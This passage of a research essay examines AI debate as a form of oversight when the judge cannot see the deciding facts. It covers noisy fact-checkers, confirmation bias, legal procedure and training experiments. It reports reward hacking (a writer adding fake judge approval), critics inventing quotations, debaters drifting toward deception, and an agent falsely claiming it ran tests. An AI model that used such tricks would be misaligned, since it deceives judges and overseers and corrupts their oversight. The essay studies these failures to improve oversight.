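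| Checks allowed | Dishonest side won, larger judge | Dishonest side won, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | not tested |

A single check increased the larger judge's wrong verdicts from 6 to 28 out of 318, too big a rise to put down to chance. The smaller judge's rose from 59 to 68 with one check, which could be chance, and to 83 with two. With twenty checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, but it judged only 39 debates. If its true error rate were 7%, it would still judge 39 debates without a mistake about one time in seventeen. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that twenty checks are better than none.

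The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but wrongly with them, and found two main causes of the errors. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the checker rejected a statement by the honest debater that was true or nearly true. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not say whether anyone disputed it. The checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which counted against the honest debater even though the payment was real.

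In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the checker was right and the judge drew the wrong conclusion. The judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, got a "yes", and decided that this debater had the better case. On the blockade question, the wrong answer relied partly on the fact that the rival state still controlled certain passes. Confirming that fact would show that the debater had read the text, but not which economy had gained more.

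The experimenter regards the false "no" answers as more of a design problem than a deep weakness of debate, and a more careful checker would presumably give fewer of them. But the judge also chose what to check without asking either debater what mattered, and neither debater saw the result. The honest debater could have explained in one sentence that the text recorded the payment, or that control of the passes did not decide the question.

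The 1.9% error rate without any checks does not show that a judge can rely on the debaters' words alone, because the dishonest debater's task was to argue for the wrong answer, not to invent facts. In a published round from the blockade debate, it accepted that the state's iron output had overtaken its earlier bronze output but called the comparison misleading. The judge was therefore hearing true facts from both sides. A debater willing to lie could have said that iron output never recovered, and a judge with no checks could not have told which account was true.

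The right answer to that question also included a date and a percentage, while the wrong answer had neither. A judge might have preferred it because it looked better supported. The experiment didn't test judges who saw the two answers without a debate, so it is unclear how much the debate contributed.

### A checker that is sometimes wrong

A check can lower accuracy even when its result contains real information. Suppose a judge has heard a debate and is 80% sure that side A is right. The judge picks one of A's statements and sends it to a checker. The statement is accurate with probability 0.95 if A is right and 0.6 if A is wrong, since a debater defending a false answer still says many true things. The checker reports "contradicted" for 20% of accurate statements and 90% of false ones. Then

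P(contradicted | A right) = 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.235,

P(contradicted | A wrong) = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is right after a report of "contradicted" is

0.8 × 0.235 / (0.8 × 0.235 + 0.2 × 0.48) = 0.188 / 0.284 ≈ 0.66.

The judge should be less sure of A but still decide for A. In 1,000 such debates, the checker will report 284 contradictions, and A will be right in 188 of those debates. A judge who switches sides after every contradiction will be right in the other 96 and in 612 of the 716 debates without a contradiction, for a total of 708. A judge who ignores the checker will be right in 800.

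The judge began with odds of four to one in A's favour, so switching makes sense only if a contradiction is more than four times as likely when A is wrong as when A is right. Here it is only about twice as likely. The judge can raise this ratio by choosing a statement that would rarely be true if A were wrong, or by finding a checker that rejects fewer accurate statements.

| Statement accurate if A is wrong | Accurate statements the checker rejects | A right after "contradicted" | Judge's best accuracy |
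|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 66% | 80.0% |
| 60% | 2% | 41% | 82.3% |
| 5% | 20% | 52% | 80.0% |
| 5% | 2% | 23% | 92.0% |

Checking the fact that decides the dispute, and checking it carefully, together raise accuracy by 12 percentage points. Either improvement alone helps little, because a careful check of a side issue rarely changes which verdict is right, and a careless check of the deciding fact leaves the judge little better informed.

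The same calculation helps explain the April 2026 results. Without checks, the larger judge was right in 312 debates and wrong in 6, odds of 52 to 1. In a debate with typical odds, the judge should switch sides only if a contradiction is more than 52 times as likely against the wrong side as against the right one. A mediocre checker is therefore most harmful to a judge that is already very accurate. Such a judge would do better to use checks only in debates where it is unsure, which Khan and colleagues' human judges could often recognise.

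An overseer can measure a checker's error rates beforehand by testing it on statements whose accuracy is known. Some of these should be partly true, like the one about the Directorate, because a checker that handles plain truths and lies well may still fail on them. The judge also needs to know the error rates, because a judge that treats every "no" as final will make the mistakes in the calculation even if the overseer understands them.

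### Looking things up with an answer already in mind

Judges could check the facts themselves, but they tend to look for evidence of what they already believe. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) paid 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right. After seeing each answer, they spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI.

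The model was right on 75% of the questions, and after their research the participants were right on 73% to 74%. They would have done as well by accepting every answer. Even when the model was wrong, their average confidence in its answer rose after the research. Their comments suggest that this was because many found nothing that specifically contradicted the model and took that as a sign it was right.

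Half of the participants also received six research questions per answer, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its own claims. These did not improve accuracy. Experts reviewed the questions for the 12 wrong answers and judged that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth, rising to 55% among those the model had marked as high priority. The experiment did not include an opposing debater, who might choose better questions if they knew where the mistake was.

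In a preliminary experiment with an older model and no online research, Recchia and colleagues showed some participants a short argument for each answer. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted with the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants who saw both arguments still did no better than the model.

To reduce this bias, an overseer can use a checker that doesn't know which answer the judge favours, and give it a neutral task. "List every inspection report for this bridge dated last year" is better than "Confirm that somebody inspected this bridge". The checker should also report where it looked, because finding no report is strong evidence that none exists if the checker searched a complete index, but finding no contradiction in 20 minutes of browsing is hardly any evidence.

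### Tools in the debaters' hands

Questioning a debater is not an independent check either. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) compared several formats on 100 school mathematics problems in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. Some debaters had a calculator, but the judge, the small model GPT-4o mini, did not.

They scored each format by how much it rewards honesty. Let *p* be the probability that the judge assigns to the right answer when an AI system argues for it, and *q* the probability that the judge assigns to the wrong answer when the system argues for that instead. Their published scores work out as 2(*p* − *q*), so the maximum is 2, and a score of 0 means that the system is rewarded equally for lying and telling the truth. For example, a format with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.6 would score 0.4.

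The four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. The judge alone scored 1.24, and a single argument that the judge could not question scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge could question a single adviser, scored 0.28 to 0.37. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the conversation made this judge easier to manipulate. A judge who lacks a fact should therefore be wary of asking a single adviser for it.

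The scores combine debaters with and without calculators, so they do not show how much the tool helped. The researchers leave search and code execution to future work. Who has such a tool matters more when a fact is missing than when the dispute is over arithmetic, because a judge can redo arithmetic. If only a debater can search the county's files, the judge has to trust the debater's account of what the search returned. To avoid this, the overseer's software would have to send the result directly to the judge, much as it checks quotations against a story.

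### Should the parties or the court find the facts?

Legal systems differ in who gathers the evidence. In the adversarial systems of Britain and the United States, the parties gather and present it, and the judge mostly listens. In the inquisitorial systems of continental Europe, Japan and Latin America, the judge takes an active part in finding it. Economists have compared the two, and much of their reasoning applies to AI debate.

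In the mathematical model in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998), an arbitrator does better by hearing both sides than by investigating, even if the arbitrator's own investigation would be as informative on average as the parties'. The advantage comes from the burden of proof. When neither side proves its case, the arbitrator can decide against whichever side should have been able to prove it.

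Suppose the bridge is equally likely to have been inspected or not. If it was, the first advocate finds proof 90% of the time. If it wasn't, the second advocate finds proof of that 20% of the time. As with the county's log, the judge should take silence as a sign that nobody inspected the bridge, and will then be right 95% of the time. An investigator who finds the truth 55% of the time, the average of 90% and 20%, and guesses the rest of the time is right 77.5% of the time.

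If both advocates had a 55% chance of finding proof, they would do no better than the investigator, so the whole gain comes from one of them being well informed. In the working-paper version, Shin (1996) attributes the result to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which is not true of the arbitrator's information.

The argument requires a judge who knows which side is better informed and draws the right conclusions from a side's silence, which real people may not do. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) found that when the deciding fact never came out in laboratory disputes, decision makers did not draw the inferences that Shin's model requires. Those who had listened to the parties were also more inclined to split the money equally. In a later analysis of these disputes, decision makers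 who had run the investigation themselves were more accurate.

The disputes came from a larger experiment that Michael Block and colleagues reported in 2000. A player called Mr. Wrong deserved to lose and knew a fact that would discredit his case. In the adversarial version, the two parties brought out the facts while the referee stayed passive. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the investigation and the parties served only as witnesses. When only Mr. Wrong knew anything about the fact, the inquisitorial version exposed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When his opponent, Mr. Right, had a clue about what it was, the adversarial version did better on both measures.

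With little effort, an overseer can often help debaters work out what to ask for by giving each one a list of the files and searches available to the other side, even if the contents must stay confidential. If the overseer cannot share these lists, the judge's own investigator has more work to do.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give a different reason to rely on partisans: they are easier to motivate. Suppose an investigator earns a bonus only if the findings change the decision. One document in favour of an inspection and one against it would cancel out, leaving the decision unchanged. An investigator who has found one therefore has a reason not to look for the other. Two advocates, each defending one side, will between them look for both. An overseer who prefers a neutral checker should reward it for accurate reports whatever verdict they support, and verify some of them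 so that the reward depends on accuracy.

Partisans usually know more, but they choose the evidence that suits them. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare a party-led court, which weighs the most favourable evidence from each side, with a neutral court, which averages a sample. They find that neither is always better. The studies in Cao and Sun's example, whose true average is 5, can illustrate this. If two advocates each show their most extreme result, a 9 and a 4, the midpoint is 6.5, an error of 1.5. A neutral investigator who picks one study at random does worse, with a typical error of 2, but one who picks five does better, with a typical error of about 0.9.

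For AI debate, these results support dividing fact-finding between the debaters and a neutral checker. The debaters know most about where the other side's case is weak, so they should propose what to check. The neutral checker should then investigate, because the overseer can't rely on a debater to report an unwelcome result. Keeping the debaters involved may also help with the bias that Recchia and colleagues observed. In a 1972 experiment by Thibaut and colleagues, decision makers' initial bias affected their verdicts less when two opposed people presented the facts than when one person did.

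### Letting both sides answer the result

Like a hostile question in court, a fact check can make an honest party look dishonest. Fluet and Lanzi explain why cross-examination makes verdicts worse when the examined party has no right to reply. For a given body of evidence, the questioning does not reduce the court's errors, but causes some of them to favour the questioner instead of the examined party. Both parties also put less effort into gathering evidence, because good evidence is less likely to win the case.

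Redirect examination, in which the party's own lawyer asks further questions afterwards, corrects much of this. It helps some dishonest parties but more honest ones, so the court makes fewer errors with the evidence it has. Fluet and Lanzi find that further questions from the judge can do the same. The parties still gather less evidence than they would without any questioning, so the net effect depends on whether the better use of evidence outweighs the smaller supply.

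A right to reply can make a noisy fact check useful in the same way. Take the case where A's statement is the deciding fact, so it is accurate only 5% of the time if A is wrong, but the checker rejects 20% of accurate statements. The judge's best accuracy was 80%, the same as without the check. Now suppose A can answer a contradiction by pointing the checker to a particular passage, and the checker then withdraws 80% of its mistaken contradictions and, because liars also argue well, 20% of its correct ones. It now rejects 4% of accurate statements and 72% of false ones. A contradiction then leaves A with only a 30% chance of being right, so the judge should side with the other debater, and accuracy rises to 87.8%.

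This depends on replies helping honest debaters more than dishonest ones. Either debater can complain about the checker, so an overseer can require each reply to identify something new for the checker to examine, such as a line in the text or a log entry, and limit each side to one or two replies.

### Did the agent run its tests?

Suppose an AI agent has changed a company's payment software. It reports that it ran all 412 tests on the final version and that all passed. A second AI system, acting as critic, disputes this. The log of the agent's work is 40,000 lines long, so the overseer cannot read it all.

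The judge first asks each side which fact would decide the dispute. A copy of the agent, defending the report, points to a complete test run after the last change to the code, and accepts that a log without one would refute the report. The critic says that the agent changed a file after its last test run. The two sides now make opposite predictions about whether the last change came before or after the last test run, and the judge can check this in several ways.

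| Check | What it can establish | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's own summary | What the agent claims | The claim is the thing in dispute |
| Compare the times of the last change and the last test run | Whether any run followed the last change | Requires a log that the agent cannot edit |
| Read the command and output of that run | Whether it covered all 412 tests | Takes longer, and output can be hard to interpret |
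| Run the tests again on the same version | Whether the program passes now | Does not reveal whether the agent ran them before |

The times are the best facts to check first, because they are quick to look up and the two debaters disagree about them. Running the tests again would not show whether the agent ran them, since the program could pass all 412 today even if the agent never ran any.

The log should come from the computer that executed the agent's commands, not from either debater, and it should be stored where the agent has no permission to write. The overseer also needs to know that nobody has deleted an entry, since the critic's case depends on there being no later run. A common method is to include in each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that a deletion leaves a mismatch.

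A separate program, the checker, reads the log and reports that the last test run ended at 14:10 and the last change came at 14:25. Both sides see this before the judge decides. The defender replies that the 14:25 change only corrected a comment, which would not affect how the code runs. This is a new factual claim, which the checker can test by comparing the two versions. The comparison shows that the change also altered a line that rounds payments to the nearest cent. The agent did not test the final version, so the report was false.

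The overseer may also want to know whether the software works, so the checker runs the tests on a clean copy of the final version. If a test fails, the software may still be fine, because some tests occasionally fail for unrelated reasons, such as a slow network. If each of the 412 tests has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.999⁴¹², or about 34%. Repeating the failed test several times will usually show whether the software is at fault.

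If all the tests pass, the overseer can accept the software and still record that the agent's report was false. If the computer had kept no log, rerunning the tests could still show whether the software worked, but the overseer would have to leave open whether the agent had tested it.

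## Training on verdicts about facts the judge cannot see

A wrong verdict normally leaves one judge mistaken about one question. When developers use verdicts as rewards, a wrong verdict also makes the winning debater more likely to repeat whatever it did to win. A trick that at first fools the judge in one debate out of a hundred can therefore become the debater's usual method.

In each round of training, the model writes several versions of an answer or argument, and the judge decides the debate that follows from each. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the versions that earned higher rewards. This favours right answers only if the judge is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Reward hacking raises the chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer, because the wrong answers that survive training are those the judge accepts.

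A missing fact makes this worse. If debaters can say the same things whatever the truth is, and the judge can check nothing, then how often skilled debaters win doesn't depend on the truth. This also holds for a writer who chooses its own answer. Once it has said that somebody inspected the bridge, it faces the same debate with its critic whether or not anybody did, so *a* = *b* for that answer. If a skilled writer can win 40% of the time with "inspected" and 30% of the time with "not inspected", training will teach it to say "inspected" about every bridge.

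### A writer, a critic and a weaker judge

The best evidence that an opponent can limit reward hacking comes from mathematics. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged during training and could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that accuracy and soon exceeded it.

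One copy of the model wrote a solution and another criticised it, with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. Both could reason privately first. The judge then decided whether the solution's final answer was right. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained the model with a judge who read only the solution, and with an answer key instead of a judge.

At its peak, the model trained with debate solved 74.7% of the test problems. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them. Kenton and colleagues consider the later stages of training more important than this small gain. After the peak, accuracy fell without a critic but levelled off with one, and the judge's verdicts continued to track the truth for much longer. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays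 near its peak is much safer to use.

In the debate runs, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the writer. The judge may have stayed reliable for longer partly because training was slower. However, the writer and critic seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through, which suggests that debate did more than delay the decline. The results also come from few runs: three without a critic, four with a critic and one with the answer key.

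Without a critic, the writer learned to add comments to its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of its solutions included such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types the top one whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question is how many orders are possible for the typing left to do after lunch. The writer reasoned that each of the first seven letters is either still on the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 could arrive at various points in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it already, so the right answer is 704. The writer added imaginary approval from the critic and the judge, along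 with the comment "Easy win", and the real judge accepted 128 as correct.

With a critic, the writer did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts. The critic learned to point out steps the writer had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. In most runs, its instructions were to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely later, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. An instruction not to invent evidence may likewise have little effect on a debater whose reward depends only on winning.

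### Critics that learn to object to everything

Kenton and colleagues needed the word limits to get these results. In preliminary runs without them, the critic wrote much longer objections and won almost every debate, and the writer's accuracy collapsed. The judge apparently mistook longer objections for stronger ones. The researchers think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. But a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

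A July 2026 experiment by another team found the same problem even with short speeches. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It often began by saying the solution looked correct, then denounced it in its final turn, when the writer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge was rejecting far more correct solutions than before.

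The writer's accuracy still kept rising, and ended between the levels reached by training without a critic and training with an answer key. This is possible because training compares one attempt with another. If the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, most of its verdicts on right solutions are mistaken, but a right solution still gets four times as much reward as a wrong one on average. The team presents these results as an illustration from one run of each version, and says it put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic.

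Kenton and colleagues suggest that the task explains part of the difference between the two experiments. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems it was given, so the other team limited its private reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues' own model could still improve a lot at both solving and criticising.

Kenton and colleagues saw similar behaviour from their critic when they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic routinely invented quotations from the writer's solution or falsely claimed that the writer had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. This judge could see the solution and so could have checked every quotation, but no judge, however capable, can check quotations from a source it cannot see.

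Letting the writer answer the critic helped the weakened judge. Its verdicts stayed more accurate, and the writer learned almost as much as it had from the normal judge in debates without a reply. The writer also learned to use capital letters and accusations, so the debates were no more honest in tone, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

Kenton and colleagues do not see a dishonest critic as necessarily a failure. They compare it to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt, since developers would keep only the writer's first answer after training. This is reasonable if right answers keep a clear advantage despite the critic's lies. It is less reassuring when the judge lacks the facts, because the judge then has more trouble telling a true objection from an invented one. An overseer who wants to rely on the debates themselves after training also needs the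 critic to be honest.

### Picking the best of many arguments

Training is expensive, so researchers sometimes imitate it by picking the most convincing of many drafts, as Khan and colleagues did. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used this method to study the writer and the critic separately. For each question, it generated 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution. Some tests added 20 replies to each criticism, which brought the total to more than 52,000 calls to the debating model per question.

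Suppose the judge ranks *N* solutions from worst to best. If the writer draws *n* of them at random, with repeats allowed, and submits the best, the chance that it submits the one ranked *k* is

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

In 10 draws from 50 equally likely solutions, the judge's favourite has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of being drawn at least once, compared with 2% in a single draw. Raising *n*, the number of draws, puts more pressure on the writer to please the judge, and Arcadia Alignment could raise the pressure on the critic separately.

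On programming tasks, putting more pressure on a writer without a critic raised its win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Letting the writer reply helped further on programming and on puzzles about coloured grids, but reduced accuracy on formal mathematical proofs. Making the critic more persuasive had no measurable effect on any task, but the main tests covered only 28 questions and could have missed a small effect.

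Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary tests that a critic that did not learn alongside the writer was no better than having no critic. Different methods may explain this disagreement. Training can teach a writer a trick that works on every question, which picking the best of 50 solutions to one question cannot do. A writer in training could learn to get past an unchanging critic, while a critic that also learns could adapt. When Kenton and colleagues trained on fewer problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question.

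In all of these experiments, the judge can see the whole problem and solution, so a capable judge could in principle find every error without help. The experiments test whether debate helps with hard reasoning. They do not show what happens when the deciding fact is in a document that only the debaters have read.

### Training on hidden stories

Researchers have trained debaters on texts the judge cannot see, but with strong safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic, an AI company, reported an early attempt using versions of its Claude 2 model and stories from QuALITY. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, much as in double consultancy. The judge had the same kind of quotation check as in Khan and colleagues' debates.

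The reward depended on the judge's confidence. If the judge gave a debater's answer probability *p*, the debater's reward was in effect

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A debater whose answer the judge gave a 90% probability received a reward of about 2.2, and its opponent lost the same amount. The model therefore gained from making the judge more certain, even in debates it was already winning.

Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%. But Anthropic was also training the judge, using the correct answers, so better debaters may not have caused the gain. Judges did not clearly do better with stronger debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later found a gain with an unchanged judge. It describes the earlier training work as showing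 no significant increase.

Before Anthropic began training the judge as well, the debater learned to open with a stock claim that the other answer might appear correct at first glance, but that a closer look supported its own. This swayed the judge whether or not it was true. Training the judge solved the problem, which suggests that overseers should update a judge on questions with known answers while the debaters learn. A judge trained this way can learn to ignore a stock phrase, but it still won't know what is in a story it cannot see.

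Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, left out the quotation check. They evolved the instructions they gave the model and left the model itself unchanged. They started with 35 short strategies in seven styles, such as logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, the strategies competed in debates about hidden stories, the worst half was discarded, and a model wrote new versions of the rest.

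In one run of 20 generations, logical strategies mostly led, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. One of the initial deceptive strategies, "You invent data", had the lowest rating of the five in its group and does not appear among the published examples from later generations. Those examples mostly told the debater to present itself as a leading expert and claim broad support from other experts. So debaters seem to have fooled the judge more easily by claiming false authority than by following a bare instruction to invent data.

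Higher-rated strategies also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89 in one test. That test used only ten questions, and one of the seven styles consisted of deliberately bad strategies, which would strengthen the correlation. Reedi and colleagues did not measure how often debaters made things up, and they warn that rewarding persuasion alone can encourage deception.

### Invention and withholding under three evidence rules

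How training affects a debater's honesty should depend on what the judge can verify. The table gives the predictions that follow from the arguments about fabrication and withholding, assuming both debaters have the record.

| Evidence rule | Invented facts | Withheld facts | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | Become more common | Matter less, because a debater can deny a fact that its opponent reveals | Deceptive strategies did well, but nobody measured invention |
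| Authenticated quotations | Move from quotations to the claims around them | Become a main way to mislead, unless the opponent quotes them | Judges became somewhat more accurate, but nobody measured either kind of dishonesty |
| Independent checks | Become rarer, except for lies that the checker misses | Become rarer only if the checker looks for omissions | One attempt, in which the debaters barely learned |

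Without verification, an invented sentence can persuade the judge as well as a real one, and a debater can write it to fit the case exactly. Invention may still increase slowly during training, because developers have usually trained the model to be honest and real passages are easier to keep consistent. Judges might even become more accurate at first, as debaters learn to report more of the text.

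The closest measurement is in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained two models with 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models based each message on a real product description, biography or news article. Simulated readers, who did not see these sources, chose between two messages, and the models learned from their choices. GPT-4o then compared the messages with the sources. The ranges in the table cover two training methods.

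| Messages that GPT-4o flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitches that misrepresented the product | 0.9% | 1.3–1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4–2.6% |
| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0–7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| News posts with disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0–4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5–6.6% |

The rates mostly rose, even though the models' instructions told them to be truthful. The exception was Llama's news posts, which became more accurate. Some of the increases are very small. If El and Zou tested one pitch for each of their 1,024 products, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to between 13 and 15, which could be chance. The writers never answered each other, and the readers chose what they liked instead of judging a question with a right answer. These results make it plausible that training a debater to win would make it invent more,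 but an opponent who has read the source might change the outcome.

Checking quotations against the source removes the reward for inventing a passage, provided that the judge ignores quotations that fail the check. Khan and colleagues' judges sometimes believed such quotations anyway, and training would teach debaters to exploit that weakness. A debater can also put a false claim next to a real quotation, for example by quoting the county's budget and adding that the next page confirms the inspection. An opponent with the files can object, but has no quotation to prove that the next page contains no such confirmation.

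Training with a strict check can also discourage honest debaters from using their best evidence. In one of Anthropic's published debates, the question was where one character had taken another, and the right answer was a prison. The debater defending that answer relied mainly on a passage about a barred door, which the software had marked as unverified. If such a passage is real but slightly miscopied, a judge who follows the rule will penalise the debater for using it, even though it is the best evidence.

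With independent checks, a debater can learn to exploit the checker as well as the judge. Suppose a checker catches 95% of ordinary lies but only 10% of a vaguer kind. If the vaguer kind makes up a tenth of all lies at the start, the checker catches 86.5% of lies overall. Suppose also that the debater, whenever it lies, copies the mix of lies that got through in the previous round. The vaguer kind then makes up 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or two thirds, of lies in the next round and 97% in the round after that. The same checker now catches only 38% of lies in the first of these rounds and 12% in the second. A penalty may still reduce the total number of lies, but a developer has to measure the checker's error rate again during training.

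Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026) came closest to training with an independent check on a text. It used the prover-estimator protocol on stories from QuALITY, and a more capable model checked the last of the prover's smaller claims. But the estimator could also read the story, and the training hardly changed the prover's behaviour. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the original claim.

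Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, and think larger models alone would not fix it. But their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters and the checks were noisy, so the experiment cannot rule out simpler explanations. It shows that rewarding honesty is not enough if the model cannot learn from the reward, but it does not test whether checks deter lying.

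Carro and colleagues propose testing panels of different judges, which might make it harder for a debater to exploit any one judge's habits. A panel would help against long speeches or emotional language if its members have different weaknesses. It would do little against invented facts, because no member can see the record.

### The experiment still missing

None of these experiments trains debaters to argue about hidden facts, leaves them free to invent evidence, and measures how often they do. Wen and colleagues came close, since their model learned to invent evidence about stories, but it had no opponent and the readers had the text. Kenton and colleagues saw a critic invent quotations, but they did not report how often this happened, and the judge could have checked the quotations.

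An experimenter could use newly written documents, so that no model knows the contents in advance, and mark the sentences that decide each question. Two debaters would read the whole document, and the judge would see only their speeches. The instructions would neither encourage nor forbid inventing facts. Separate groups of debaters would train under each of the three evidence rules, and another group would train without an opponent. In at least the main version, the judge should stay the same so that any change comes from the debaters.

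At several points in training, people or a separate model with the document would check a random sample of the debaters' claims. Their findings must not affect the reward, or the debaters could learn to get past them too. The main measurements would be:

- the share of claims that the document contradicts or does not support, counted separately for the sides with the right and wrong answers;
- how often a deciding sentence appears in the debate, and which side shows it;
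- the judge's accuracy on new questions, alongside its accuracy with the full document and with no debate.

The experimenter would need about 1,140 claims at each point to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in invention from 2% of claims to 4%, and more if claims from the same debate tend to be false together. If invention rose but the judge's accuracy did not fall, that would suggest opponents were exposing the lies. If accuracy fell only in the group without verification, the evidence rule would probably explain the difference. If invention stayed rare in every group, the models' earlier honesty training may have survived, so the experimenter should train for longer before concluding that debate prevented invention.
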